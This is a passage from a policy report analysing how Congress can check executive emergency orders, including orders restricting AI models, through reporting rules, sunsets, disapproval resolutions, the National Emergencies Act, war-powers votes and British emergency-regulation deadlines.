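**Reporting** is the easiest tool to defend legally. Congress can require a report before or after an action and specify what it must contain and who must receive it. A rule requiring the Commerce Department to send Congress each is-informed letter about an AI model, with the evidence behind it, would have answered many of the questions members asked in June 2026, but it would not have given them power to end the order.

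**Report-and-wait rules** are also constitutionally safe in their basic form. The *Chadha* majority mentioned them with approval, citing a law that delayed new federal court rules until Congress had time to review them. Congress used that time in 1973, but it still had to legislate to hold up proposed rules of evidence and later rewrite them.

The constitutional position is less clear if Congress can extend the wait, and the Congressional Research Service regards the question as unsettled. Under a 2017 law on Russia sanctions, the president must wait 30 days before taking certain steps. If Congress passes a resolution of disapproval in that time, the wait continues while the president considers the resolution, and continues again after a veto so that Congress can try to override it. Simple majorities in both chambers can therefore delay the president even if they cannot override the veto.

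A **joint resolution of disapproval** avoids the problem in *Chadha* because it goes to the president to sign or veto. The best-known example is in the Congressional Review Act. Once Congress has used that procedure to cancel a rule, the agency cannot issue another in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it.

The Congressional Review Act works best just after a change of president. Congress first used it successfully in 2001, shortly after George W. Bush took office, to overturn a Clinton administration rule on workplace injuries. The act's record is therefore poor evidence that Congress could use a similar procedure to end a sitting president's emergency order.

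Under an **approval requirement**, the two houses effectively make the decision, because the president will rarely veto a resolution that approves his own plan. The main drawback is the workload. Between 1948 and 1952, many suspensions of deportation needed approval by both houses, and after only a year a House committee complained that thousands of cases were making the system unworkable. AI emergency orders would presumably be much rarer.

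A **sunset** ends a power on a set date without a vote. *Chadha* expressly allows Congress to limit how long an authorization lasts. In 1787, when delegates to the Constitutional Convention worried that a president could veto the repeal of a law, Madison expected Congress to give doubtful laws an end date, so that they would need "renewal instead of repeal".

Congress can also authorize one of its houses or an audit official to **sue the executive**. A suit helps only if the order is unlawful, not just unwise, and the court accepts that Congress has suffered a concrete injury.

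### Is an approval requirement a veto in disguise?

The legal weakness of approval requirements is that either house can block an action by refusing to approve it, which looks a lot like the one-house veto that the Supreme Court struck down.

Lawyers have argued about this mainly because of the REINS Act, a bill that has passed the House but never become law. It would stop major agency rules from taking effect until Congress approved them by joint resolution. No court has ruled on the idea.

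The bill's defenders say that it follows *Chadha* exactly, because both houses must approve a rule and the approval then goes to the president. They argue that agencies could only propose major rules, not make them, so a house that declined to approve a proposal would not change anyone's legal rights, any more than it does when it ignores a bill. White wrote that requiring a positive vote by both houses would satisfy the two-house rule "under any analysis".

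Opponents reply that a rule would still be a rule even if the bill called it a proposal. An agency would still have to follow the full legal process for making a rule, and the courts might still be able to review the result. The rule would then need only the consent of both houses, so either house could defeat it by doing nothing. In practice, they argue, this would give each house the same power the House used against Chadha.

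The defenders have the better argument for rules that have not yet taken effect, because *Chadha* depends on whether a vote changes legal rights. Emergency orders are a harder case because an order subject to an approval deadline is already in force. If one house refuses to approve it, a company regains its rights and an agency loses its power. An opponent could argue that *Chadha* requires legislation for such a change.

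Congress can largely answer that objection in how it drafts the statute. If a statute lets an agency take a model offline for at most 14 days, the order ends because of a limit that both houses passed and the president signed. A longer shutdown would need a new law, and Congress would not be canceling anything by refusing to pass one. But a statute that gives the agency an unlimited power and then lets either house end it by withholding approval is much closer to the old veto. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar distinction, warning that approval requirements are riskier when Congress adds them to an existing power without withdrawing it.

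This matters for export controls, where the Commerce Department already has an open-ended power. Putting a time limit on that power for orders against AI models would be safer than adding an approval vote. If a court severed the approval vote and struck it down, the open-ended power would remain.

### Which tools fit action that cannot wait

| Tool | Can the executive act at once? | What ends the action if the president objects? | Legal position |
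|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes | A new law, passed over a veto | Secure |
| Report-and-wait rule | No, unless the law allows interim steps | A new law, passed over a veto | Secure if the wait is fixed |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | Two-thirds of those voting in each house | Secure |
| Approval deadline | Yes, until the deadline | Either house declines to approve | Untested; depends on drafting |
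| Sunset on each order | Yes | The date arrives | Secure |

A report-and-wait rule is the worst fit for the first hours of an emergency because it delays executive action when speed matters most. Reporting requirements and disapproval resolutions allow immediate action but leave a determined president in control afterwards.

The best option is for each order to expire on a set date unless Congress extends it by law, with a fast-track procedure for passing that law. A sunset on the underlying power usually comes too late. In June 2026, for example, parts of the Defense Production Act were due to expire on 30 September, which would not have helped a company that had to comply with an order on the evening it was issued.

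An expiry date is easy to defeat, however, if the executive can issue the same order again the next day. To prevent this, Congress would need a ban on reissuing expired orders, like the Congressional Review Act's ban on reissuing a cancelled rule. It would also have to decide what counts as the same order when a company has released a slightly different model or the government has found new evidence of danger.

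## How does Congress end a national emergency, and how often has it succeeded?

Congress ends a national emergency by passing a joint resolution that the president signs, or by passing it again over a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each house. It has succeeded once, in 2023, when the president had already announced that the emergency would end the following month. Both houses have also voted to end two other emergencies, over the southern border (in 2019) and over trade with Canada (in 2025 and 2026), but neither emergency ended as a result.

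The procedure for ending a national emergency would apply if a president acted against an AI system under a statute that requires an emergency declaration. It did not apply to the Anthropic order, which did not depend on a declared emergency.

### Declaring an emergency and keeping it going

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after discovering how many old emergencies were still in force. *Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) traces the act to 1970, when President Nixon used the emergency provisions of a Civil War-era law to justify funding military action in Cambodia. The Senate responded by listing every emergency power Congress had given to presidents. A special committee set out to study ending the emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, and found that four emergencies were still in force.

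The act ended the powers that rested on those four and set rules for new emergencies. The text, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, requires the president to declare an emergency specifically, publish the declaration and send it to Congress immediately. The president must also name the statutory powers the government will use, but Congress does not vote at this stage.

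The most important of those powers for AI come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions. To use them, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. A president could try to use the act to bar foreign customers from an AI model, much as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

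Presidents have easily renewed emergencies each year, since renewal takes only a published notice. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, which President Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

The act also requires each house to "meet to consider a vote" on ending an emergency within six months of the declaration, and every six months after that. Members who supported the bill in 1975 thought this would force Congress to consider the question regularly, but it hasn't. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1979 and 1980, and there is no public record of another such review until 2005. Congress now treats the rule as allowing a vote every six months rather than requiring one.

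Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the special committee of the 1970s, sponsored the 1985 amendment that replaced the act's concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. He argued that the change made little practical difference, because Congress and a president who disagreed would reach "the same point of impasse" either way. But the original rule as written left no impasse, because simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency over the president's objection.

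### The termination timetable, day by day

Any member of either house can introduce a termination resolution at any time. The act then sets a deadline for each step, and the sum of these deadlines is the longest the process should take if everyone meets them. The last column below shows the dates for a resolution introduced on 12 June 2026, the day of the Anthropic order, if that order had rested on a national emergency.

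| Step | Time allowed | Total days | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee in the first house reports | 15 days | 15 | 27 June |
| First house votes | 3 days | 18 | 30 June |
| Committee in the second house reports | 15 days | 33 | 15 July |
| Second house votes | 3 days | 36 | 18 July |
| Negotiators agree a common text, if the two versions differ | 6 days | 42 | 24 July |
| Both houses vote on the common text | 6 days | 48 | 30 July |
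| President signs or vetoes | 10 days, not counting Sundays | 60 | 11 August |
| Both houses vote to override a veto | No limit | – | – |

If both houses pass the same text, they can skip the negotiations, and the president must decide by 30 July, 48 days after the start. Either way, the first house could have waited to vote until 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted its order. The 60-day total also depends on each house passing its papers on immediately and appointing its negotiators the same day, but the act requires only that they do so "promptly".

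The fastest lawful route is far shorter because the act sets no minimum times. Both houses could pass a resolution on the day a member introduces it, and the president could sign it that evening. But that would require the agreement of House leaders, practically every senator and the president, and a president who agrees can end the emergency alone by proclamation.

If the committees oppose a resolution, its supporters must wait 15 days before they can force a vote in the first house and another 15 in the second, so it takes at least 30 days to reach the president. Introducing identical resolutions in both houses on the same day doesn't avoid the delay, because one of the two texts must still pass both houses and the act doesn't require either house to take up the other's version.

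Three termination resolutions have reached a president, and Congress handled all of them mostly through special agreements instead of the statutory procedure.

| Resolution | Introduced | Passed both houses | President's decision | Override vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border emergency, first attempt | 22 February 2019 | Day 20 | Vetoed on day 21 | Failed on day 32 |
| Border emergency, second attempt | 10 September 2019 | Day 17 | Vetoed on day 35 | Failed on day 37 |
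| COVID-19 emergency | 9 January 2023 | Day 79 | Signed on day 91 | – |

The second border resolution passed both houses in 17 days, so Congress can just about pass a resolution within the length of the Anthropic shutdown. No president signed or vetoed any of the three resolutions in that time. An override would take longer still because the act has no fast track for vetoed resolutions, and ending debate in the Senate may take 60 votes.

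### The border emergency and the two-thirds rule

On 15 February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border, which allowed him to use defence money for a wall there. The House voted to end it 11 days later, by 245 to 182, and the Senate agreed on 14 March, by 59 to 41. Under the National Emergencies Act as Congress wrote it in 1976, the emergency would have ended that day. But Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

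Congress tried again in September, after a new six-month period had begun, and failed again. Support had not grown, as fewer members voted and the share in favour of ending the emergency was between 56% and 60% in every vote that year.

The table covers the main votes on US national emergencies since 2019. The fourth column shows how many votes a veto override would have needed if the same members had voted.

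| Emergency | House or Senate | Vote to end it | Two-thirds | Result against two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | House, February 2019 | 245–182 | 285 | 40 short |
| Border | Senate, March 2019 | 59–41 | 67 | 8 short |
| Border (override) | House, March 2019 | 248–181 | 286 | 38 short |
| Border | Senate, September 2019 | 54–41 | 64 | 10 short |
| Border | House, September 2019 | 236–174 | 274 | 38 short |
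| Border (override) | Senate, October 2019 | 53–36 | 60 | 7 short |
| COVID-19 | Senate, March 2022 | 48–47 | 64 | 16 short |
| COVID-19 | Senate, November 2022 | 62–36 | 66 | 4 short |
| COVID-19 | House, February 2023 | 229–197 | 284 | 55 short |
| COVID-19 | Senate, March 2023 | 68–23 | 61 | 7 over |
| Energy | Senate, February 2025 | 47–52 | 66 | 19 short |
| Energy | Senate, October 2025 | 47–51 | 66 | 19 short |
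| Canada tariffs | Senate, October 2025 | 50–46 | 64 | 14 short |
| Canada tariffs | House, February 2026 | 219–211 | 287 | 68 short |

Only one vote in the table reached two-thirds, and it came after the president had stopped defending the emergency. The Senate has come fairly close several times, but the House has never come within 35 votes of that threshold.

Between 1976 and February 2025, members of Congress introduced 16 resolutions to terminate national emergencies. One became law, and presidents vetoed two. Two more passed the Senate but not the House. The House voted down five on one day in July 2023, all aimed at old sanctions emergencies covering the Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria. Each got between 26 and 30 votes in favor. Neither house held a vote on passage of the other six.

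One of those six may have worked anyway. In October 2005, Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end an emergency that President George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked the proclamation 14 days later, just before Miller could force the House to act on the resolution. The timing suggests that the coming vote influenced Bush, although he may have had other reasons.

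### The COVID-19 emergency ends a month early

The resolution that became law ended the COVID-19 emergency, but its success meant little. President Trump declared the emergency in March 2020, and President Biden continued it. The Senate voted to end it in March 2022 and again that November, but the House did not act on either resolution. After Republicans won control of the House late that year, the House passed a new resolution on 1 February 2023.

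By then Biden had announced that the emergency would end in May. He signed the resolution on 10 April, so Congress shortened an emergency of more than three years by about a month. Dreeben and colleagues point out that he could have vetoed it without being overridden, since the House vote was far below two-thirds. They count this as a case of a president handing power back voluntarily. That reading is fair, but the case is weak evidence that Congress can end an emergency a president wants to keep.

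The Senate took almost two months to act on the House resolution, apparently because it had already voted on the same emergency the previous November. The Senate seems to allow one fast-track vote in each six-month period, counted from the date of the declaration. A new period began on 13 March, and the committee lost control of the resolution 15 days later.

If opponents of an AI emergency order force a vote in the first week, before most senators have seen any evidence, and lose, they may have to wait up to six months for another guaranteed vote. Waiting for a briefing would improve their chances, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

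### How the House stopped the calendar

The act's deadlines are rules of each house, and the Constitution lets each house change its own rules, as Congress acknowledged in the act. A simple majority in the House can therefore set aside the fast-track procedure without the agreement of the Senate or the president.

Democrats were the first to cancel the fast track. In February 2019, the resolution that scheduled the first border vote also cancelled it for any later attempt to end the same emergency during that Congress. In June 2021, the House cancelled it for a COVID-19 resolution by the Republican Paul Gosar. He introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House then cancelled the fast track for every resolution on that emergency. This is why the two Senate votes of 2022 did not end the emergency.

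In March 2025, Republicans used a different method to protect the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs. The House passed a resolution declaring that each day "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the committee's 15-day deadline. The deadline therefore could not expire, and no member could force a vote.

Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) describes three resolutions that used the device. The first protected the February 2025 emergencies until 3 January 2026. The second, in April, protected the emergency behind Trump's worldwide "reciprocal" tariffs through September, and the third extended that protection into 2026. The House first set the third to expire on 31 March but then moved the date up to the end of January, according to a member's floor speech published by GovInfo. The member called the device an "accounting trick".

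House leaders tried to renew it on 10 February 2026, this time until 31 July. The extension would have covered four emergencies, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service. The leaders put the extension in a procedural resolution for unrelated bills on police equipment, undersea cables and critical minerals, so Republicans who wanted to block it had to hold up their own party's business.

The leaders delayed the vote from early afternoon until 8:30 in the evening while they tried to win over five hesitant Republicans. Two gave in, including Tom McClintock, who said it would be unwise to change anything before the Supreme Court had ruled on the tariffs. The other three, Thomas Massie, Don Bacon and Kevin Kiley, voted with every Democrat, and the resolution failed by 214 to 217, as the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of February 10, 2026* (2026) records.

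The calendar rule is therefore no longer in force for those emergencies, but the House could adopt it again. A House majority that supported an emergency order on AI could stop the count of days within days of the declaration, before the first 15-day period ended.

### Energy and tariffs, 2025 and 2026

The energy emergency that Trump declared on his first day back in office is the closest to AI of those Congress has voted on, because data centres are a major source of new electricity demand. The declaration lets the administration bypass environmental rules to build the energy projects it prefers, according to Brugger (2025), in *Dems decry ‘sham’ energy emergency but fail to kill it*. This emergency may help the AI industry expand, whereas an order against a model would restrict AI.

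Senator Tim Kaine forced two Senate votes on ending the emergency. He lost the first by 47 to 52 on 26 February 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025) and the second by 47 to 51 on 8 October. No Republican supported him in either vote. The veto made no difference because Kaine did not have a majority. The emergency would also have survived in the Senate if the law had required Congress to approve it by a deadline.

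On 1 February 2025 Trump declared an emergency over illegal drugs and used it to impose a 25% tariff on most Canadian imports. The Senate voted to end that emergency on 2 April, but the House had already stopped counting calendar days toward a required vote. The Senate passed a second resolution on 29 October by 50 to 46, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. A day earlier it had also voted to block tariffs on Brazilian goods, according to *Senate votes to block tariffs on Canada*, an article republished by Senator Tim Kaine's office. The House received the Canadian resolution on 31 October and left it "at the desk", without sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket.

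Once the calendar rule had failed, the House voted on the Canada emergency within a day. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, had introduced a resolution the previous spring, and Speaker Mike Johnson had kept it off the floor since then, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein In Trump's Canada Tariffs*. The resolution passed 219 to 211 on 11 February 2026. Fortune's *Trump tariffs on Canada slapped down in 219-211 bipartisan vote* (2026) called the vote a rare but largely symbolic rebuke because Trump was very unlikely to sign the resolution.

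Each house had now voted to end the same emergency, but in separate resolutions. Neither had passed the other's, so Trump did not have to sign or veto either one. The House resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee on 12 February, and Legilist, a site that tracks bills, listed no further action six months later. The House could have sent the Senate's October resolution to the president by passing it instead of its own. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it, but he would at least have had to reject the decision of both houses publicly.

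### What the Supreme Court said about getting power back

The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs on 20 February 2026, nine days after the House vote. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that IEEPA does not allow a president to impose tariffs. The act lists what the president may do in an emergency, including blocking, regulating and prohibiting imports, but does not mention tariffs or duties. The majority thought Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the president part of its power to tax.

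Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, on the government's reading of the statute, a president could impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency that no court could review, and only "a veto-proof majority in Congress" could stop them. He took this as a reason to doubt that Congress had granted such a power in vague language. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the statute.

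Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, writing that a private employer can withdraw authority from an agent who goes too far, but Congress needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses to do the same. In the passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he asks what president isn't "keen on his own authority". He accepted that Congress might sometimes use its control of spending to persuade a president not to veto a bill.

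Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed in his dissent, writing that Congress "is not a helpless bystander" because it can use spending, confirmations and oversight to pressure a president. Dreeben and colleagues think history supports him. In 2011, for instance, Congress attached limits on moving Guantanamo detainees to a spending bill that President Obama felt unable to veto. In 2025 it repealed two old authorizations for war against Iraq in the annual defence bill. Dreeben and colleagues also argue that judges are badly placed to predict whether Congress could win back a particular power.

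That last objection is a good one, but their examples are about recovering a power over months or years. The Iraq authorizations dated from 1991 and 2002. Another example, a 76-day gap in Department of Homeland Security funding in 2026, ended without the reforms to immigration enforcement Democrats had demanded. Gorsuch's description is closer to the truth for an emergency order that lasts 18 days, because Congress would have to find a bill the president badly needed during those 18 days.

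The courts were also slow, and the ruling came more than a year after the president declared the Canada emergency. It ended the tariffs but not the emergency, because the Court decided only what a president may do under one.

An AI company should be cautious about relying on the decision. The justices said they were not defining the full limits of the power to regulate imports. An order barring foreign customers from using a model looks much closer than a tariff to the blocking and prohibiting that IEEPA expressly allows. Roberts did refuse to exempt emergency statutes from the requirement of clear permission from Congress. That might help a company facing an unusually sweeping order, but only two other justices joined him on that point.

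### Bills to end emergencies after 30 days

The best-known proposal for changing these rules is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019. It would end a new emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, and Congress would then have to approve it again each year.

The border emergency would probably have lapsed under this rule, because the Senate voted against it three days before its 30 days would have run out on 17 March 2019. The energy emergency would probably have continued, because a majority of the Senate supported it. The Canada emergency is harder to judge, because the first Senate vote against it came two months after the declaration, and Republicans might have been less willing to oppose a new president in his first weeks.

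An approval deadline would also have made the calendar rule useless. House leaders kept the tariff emergencies going by preventing a vote, which would not work if emergencies expired without approval. They could still have tried to stop the 30-day count, but one house could not change that deadline alone, because it would be a limit on the president's power rather than a rule of House procedure.

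The proposal would have a limited effect on AI. The Anthropic shutdown lasted less than thirty days, and the deadline would not apply to an order issued under export-control law. The 2019 bill also kept the existing rules for emergencies that rely only on IEEPA, the emergency statute a president would be most likely to use against an AI model. Lawmakers made that exception to protect long-running sanctions programmes, but they could protect those by exempting only existing emergencies.

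Members of both parties have supported bills of this kind, and committees in both houses approved versions in 2024. None had become law by June 2026, when Dreeben and colleagues wrote that a president could still renew an emergency every year without a vote in Congress.

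## Does a resolution without the president's signature change what the executive does?

A resolution without the president's signature rarely changes what the executive does unless the executive will soon need something else from Congress. In June 2026 both houses voted to direct President Trump to end the war with Iran, and within a month he was bombing the country again. Federal agencies have more reason to follow committee instructions that lack legal force, because Congress decides their funding every year. An emergency order against an AI model gives Congress much less leverage of this kind, because issuing it costs almost nothing and it may end before the next budget.

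### The War Powers Resolution of 1973

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto, after the US bombed Cambodia without congressional authorization. The law requires a president who sends forces into combat without Congress's approval to report to Congress within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. Section 5(c) adds a legislative veto, which lets the two houses order a withdrawal at any time by concurrent resolution.

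The legislative veto in section 5(c) probably did not survive *Chadha*. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, calls this the conventional wisdom, although no court has ruled on the section. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, disagrees because it argues that Congress wrote the section specifically to bind the president. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* cites a related argument by the law professor Michael Glennon that the Supreme Court could treat war differently because the Constitution gives Congress its own powers over it. Just Security's contributors doubt that the current Court would agree. Even if it did, the argument would offer little support for vetoing an AI order issued under a power Congress delegated by statute.

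After the ruling, Congress added a fast track for joint resolutions on withdrawal, but only in the Senate. Ten days after a senator introduces one, a simple majority can take it out of committee. The House still has a fast track only for concurrent resolutions, so representatives can force a vote on a measure that probably binds nobody. Senators can force a vote on a joint resolution, but the president can veto it.

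### The votes on the Iran war

American and Israeli forces began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. By early June, seven joint resolutions to end US involvement had failed in the Senate and two concurrent resolutions had failed in the House.

The 60-day limit did not stop the war either. The United States and Iran agreed a ceasefire on 7 April. On 1 May, 60 days after the president's first report was due, the White House told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire, so the 60-day count had stopped. Lawyers writing for Just Security rejected this because American military operations were continuing. An approval deadline constrains the executive less when the executive can define what counts as ending the action, as it did here.

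Opinion in Congress was already shifting, which Anderson attributes partly to the war's growing unpopularity and partly to Trump's decision to continue past the 60 days. On 19 May the Senate voted to take a joint resolution out of committee. House leaders postponed a vote planned for the next day, apparently because they expected to lose it, but the House passed its concurrent resolution two weeks later.

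The table lists the main votes from then on. The first number in each result is the vote in favour of ending the war.

| Date in 2026 | Days since bombing began | House or Senate | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | 80 | Senate | Joint resolution (motion to take it out of committee) | Agreed, 50–47 |
| 3 June | 95 | House | First concurrent resolution | Passed, 215–208 |
| 16 June | 108 | Senate | Another joint resolution (same motion) | Failed, 47–48 |
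| 23 June | 115 | Senate | First concurrent resolution | Passed, 50–48 |
| 23 July | 145 | House | Second concurrent resolution | Passed, 214–208 |
| 23 July | 145 | Senate | A separate Senate resolution | Failed, 47–49 |
| 15 September | 199 | House | Third concurrent resolution | Passed, 220–204 |
| 24 September | 208 | Senate | Second concurrent resolution | Failed, 49–50 |
| 19 November | 264 | Senate | Third concurrent resolution | Failed, 48–51 |

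The final vote on the first resolution took place on Tuesday 23 June, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Floor Activity* (2026), although some press coverage gives Monday. It was the first time both houses had passed a concurrent resolution under the 1973 law.

Four Republicans voted for the resolution and one Democrat voted against it. Two other Republicans were absent. Mitch McConnell was in hospital, and Dave McCormick had spent part of the day travelling with Trump, according to Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026). If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed on a 50–50 tie.

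A week earlier, the Senate had voted 47–48 against taking another joint resolution, which would have been binding if enacted, out of committee, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, June 16, 2026* (2026). Opponents of the war then chose to press the concurrent resolution before trying again with a joint one, which Trump would probably have vetoed. Senator Cory Booker supported this approach but admitted that it "has flaws".

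### What happened after both houses had voted

Neither house passed a resolution against the war until 95 days after the bombing started, and it took 115 days for both to pass the same one. The Anthropic shutdown, by comparison, lasted 18 days. The law's timetable allows each house 18 days to handle a concurrent resolution, but members don't always press for a vote as soon as they can. Representative Seth Moulton introduced the third resolution on 28 April, and the House passed it 140 days later.

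On the day of the June vote, a White House official said it had "no significance" and blamed it on "Republican absences", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). The official added that there were no hostilities to withdraw from because they had ended with the April ceasefire. Before the vote, Senator James Risch, a Republican, had told colleagues that the president "isn't going to pay any attention to it", according to the Congressional Record published by GovInfo.

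At that point the resolution had little fighting to stop, because the ceasefire was holding and talks were under way. It faced its real test in July, when Trump declared the ceasefire "over", reinstated a naval blockade and resumed bombing. Four American troops in the Middle East were killed days before the House voted again on 23 July, according to Roll Call's *Resolution calling on Trump to end Iran war approved in House* (2026). The Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026) reported that the White House responded to that day's votes by pointing out that such resolutions lack the force of law.

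Just Security's contributors believe the administration was treating the new strikes as a separate conflict with its own 60-day limit. Reissuing an expired AI order would likewise start a new time limit.

Trump therefore did not change his conduct as Congress had directed. The votes may have discouraged a larger operation, such as sending ground troops, but that would be hard to show. During the November debate, Senator Tim Kaine said the president had still not complied with the June resolution, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026).

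Support in the Senate did not keep growing, either. Reuters' *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026) reported that the second concurrent resolution failed by one vote in September. Republicans then lost their congressional majorities in the November midterms, and the war was widely seen as one cause. Two weeks later, the Senate rejected the third resolution by a slightly wider margin. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the September resolution, voted against this one, according to IANS's *US Senate rejects Iran war-powers bid in first vote since midterms* (2026). Congress had by then voted 21 times on the war, according to a New York Times count cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Senate Republicans block war powers resolution seeking to end Iran war* (2026).

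The House became more willing to oppose the war, but even its largest majority, 220 to 204, was 63 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### What an unsigned resolution can do in court

Anderson argues that resolutions like the one passed in June can matter legally even though they are not law. Presidents justify using force without authorization partly by pointing to a long history in which Congress did not object. A formal objection by both houses weakens that claim.

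The argument draws on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and at its "lowest ebb" when the action conflicts with the "expressed or implied will" of Congress. That phrase suggests that Congress can show its opposition without passing a law.

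A resolution might also make courts more willing to hear a case. They usually avoid disputes over war powers, but some judges have suggested that they would hear one if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse", and a vote by both houses would be good evidence of that.

These arguments would be much weaker against most emergency orders on AI. In the Iran war Trump relied on his own constitutional authority, whereas an is-informed letter or an order under emergency sanctions law rests on a statute. If the statute covers the order, the president has authorization from Congress, and a concurrent resolution cannot repeal that statute. A company facing an order also has less need to show an impasse to get into court, because it can point to its own losses.

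The exception would be a president who took over data centres without clear statutory authority, much as Truman did with the steel mills. A vote by both houses might then substantially influence a judge, though probably not within days.

### Why agencies still listen to committees

Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes into law even though they are unenforceable. It enacted nearly 1,000 between the *Chadha* decision in June 1983 and the end of 2013, according to one survey cited by the Congressional Research Service. That is more than three times the 295 it had written by 1975, although the two counts may have used different methods.

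By writing committee-approval requirements into spending laws, some legislators may hope to give the Supreme Court a reason to reconsider *Chadha*. A more practical explanation is that agencies have a reason to comply. If a law requires an agency to get a committee's approval before it moves money from one programme to another, the agency could lawfully ignore the committee. But it will need money again next year, and the committee could respond by recommending less or attaching detailed conditions, so asking for approval is usually easier.

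The number of legislative vetoes shows that legislators think they are worth writing, but not how often agencies obey them. The Congressional Research Service says only that agencies may choose to comply. Compliance is hard to count because it happens privately, in letters and phone calls between officials and committee staff.

Congress has leverage through annual funding, which runs out unless Congress votes for more. Here the executive needs a majority to keep its money. A president can veto a spending bill over a condition in it, but the veto also blocks the money.

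Congress has sometimes restricted the executive through funding and defence bills, even in wartime. In 1973 it began cutting off funds for the bombing of Cambodia, which forced the Nixon administration to stop. During Trump's first term, majorities in both houses opposed American involvement in the war in Yemen but could not override his veto. They later added limits on some activities to annual defence bills, and Trump accepted them because he needed the rest of those bills.

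The Iran votes could eventually have a similar effect. Fortune (2026) noted in June that the administration had started the war on its own but now needed Congress to pay for it. Just Security's contributors want Congress to ban spending on further unauthorized hostilities, including through the extra war funding the administration has requested. If Congress passes such a ban, the earlier votes will have helped by showing which members would support it.

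### Less leverage over an emergency order

An order against an AI model costs the government almost nothing. The Commerce Department took two models offline with a letter, and the company and its customers bore nearly all the cost. Congress could not have ended the order by refusing to fund it, the way it could end a bombing campaign.

Congress would have somewhat more influence if the executive took over computing capacity, because the government would normally have to pay for what it used. But an agency might already have enough money for the first few weeks.

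Timing also favours the executive. A committee that must approve a transfer of funds can delay it by not replying. But an emergency order takes effect before any committee hears about it, so the committee has to persuade officials to undo what they have just done. Any budget cut may be months away, and officials who believe a model is dangerous will probably risk it. In the Anthropic case, the budget hearing came two weeks after the order ended.

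Informal vetoes also depend on a continuing relationship. An agency that moves money several times a year deals with the same committee repeatedly and has many reasons not to offend it. Shutting down a leading AI model is likely to be rare, and the decision may be made by cabinet members or the president, who have more at stake in it than a budget officer does and less to fear from a committee.

A quick vote in one house might still help a company that is negotiating with the government, since officials may want to settle before opposition grows. President Bush revoked his Hurricane Katrina proclamation just before a House vote, which suggests that this can happen, but he was giving up a measure he could do without. A failed vote could hurt the company by showing officials that they had nothing to fear from Congress.

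Committees have a better chance of influencing how an agency handles the next order. For example, they could offer the Commerce Department more enforcement money if it promises to send them, within a day, any letter restricting an AI model and the supporting evidence. The department would have no legal duty to keep that promise, but it would have a reason to, because it would be asking the committees for more money the following year.

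## Do deadlines for parliamentary approval of emergency regulations work better?

Approval deadlines give a legislature more power than a termination resolution does, because emergency action ends unless legislators vote for it and no president can veto the outcome. In practice, they have been less effective than this design suggests. British ministers have never used the act with the strictest deadline. During the Covid-19 pandemic they relied on a looser procedure, under which Parliament often voted weeks after rules took effect. One set of regulations lapsed, but only because officials failed to schedule a vote in time.

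Like annual funding, an approval deadline forces the executive to seek majority support. But the deadline applies to the emergency action itself, so legislators don't have to wait for the next budget to use their leverage.

### Seven days to approve, 30 days to run

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, *Emergency powers*, lets the British government make regulations that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. The monarch formally makes them, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage.

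The government must meet three conditions to make emergency regulations. An emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, the regulations must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and the need for them must be urgent. The act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. A threat to human welfare must involve a harm on a fixed list, which includes deaths, damage to property and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services. Whoever makes the regulations must also state at the start that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights law.

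Ministers must lay the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and both Houses then have seven days, starting that day, to approve them. Even with approval, the regulations expire 30 days after the government makes them. Ministers can then make new ones, but these also need both Houses' approval within seven days.

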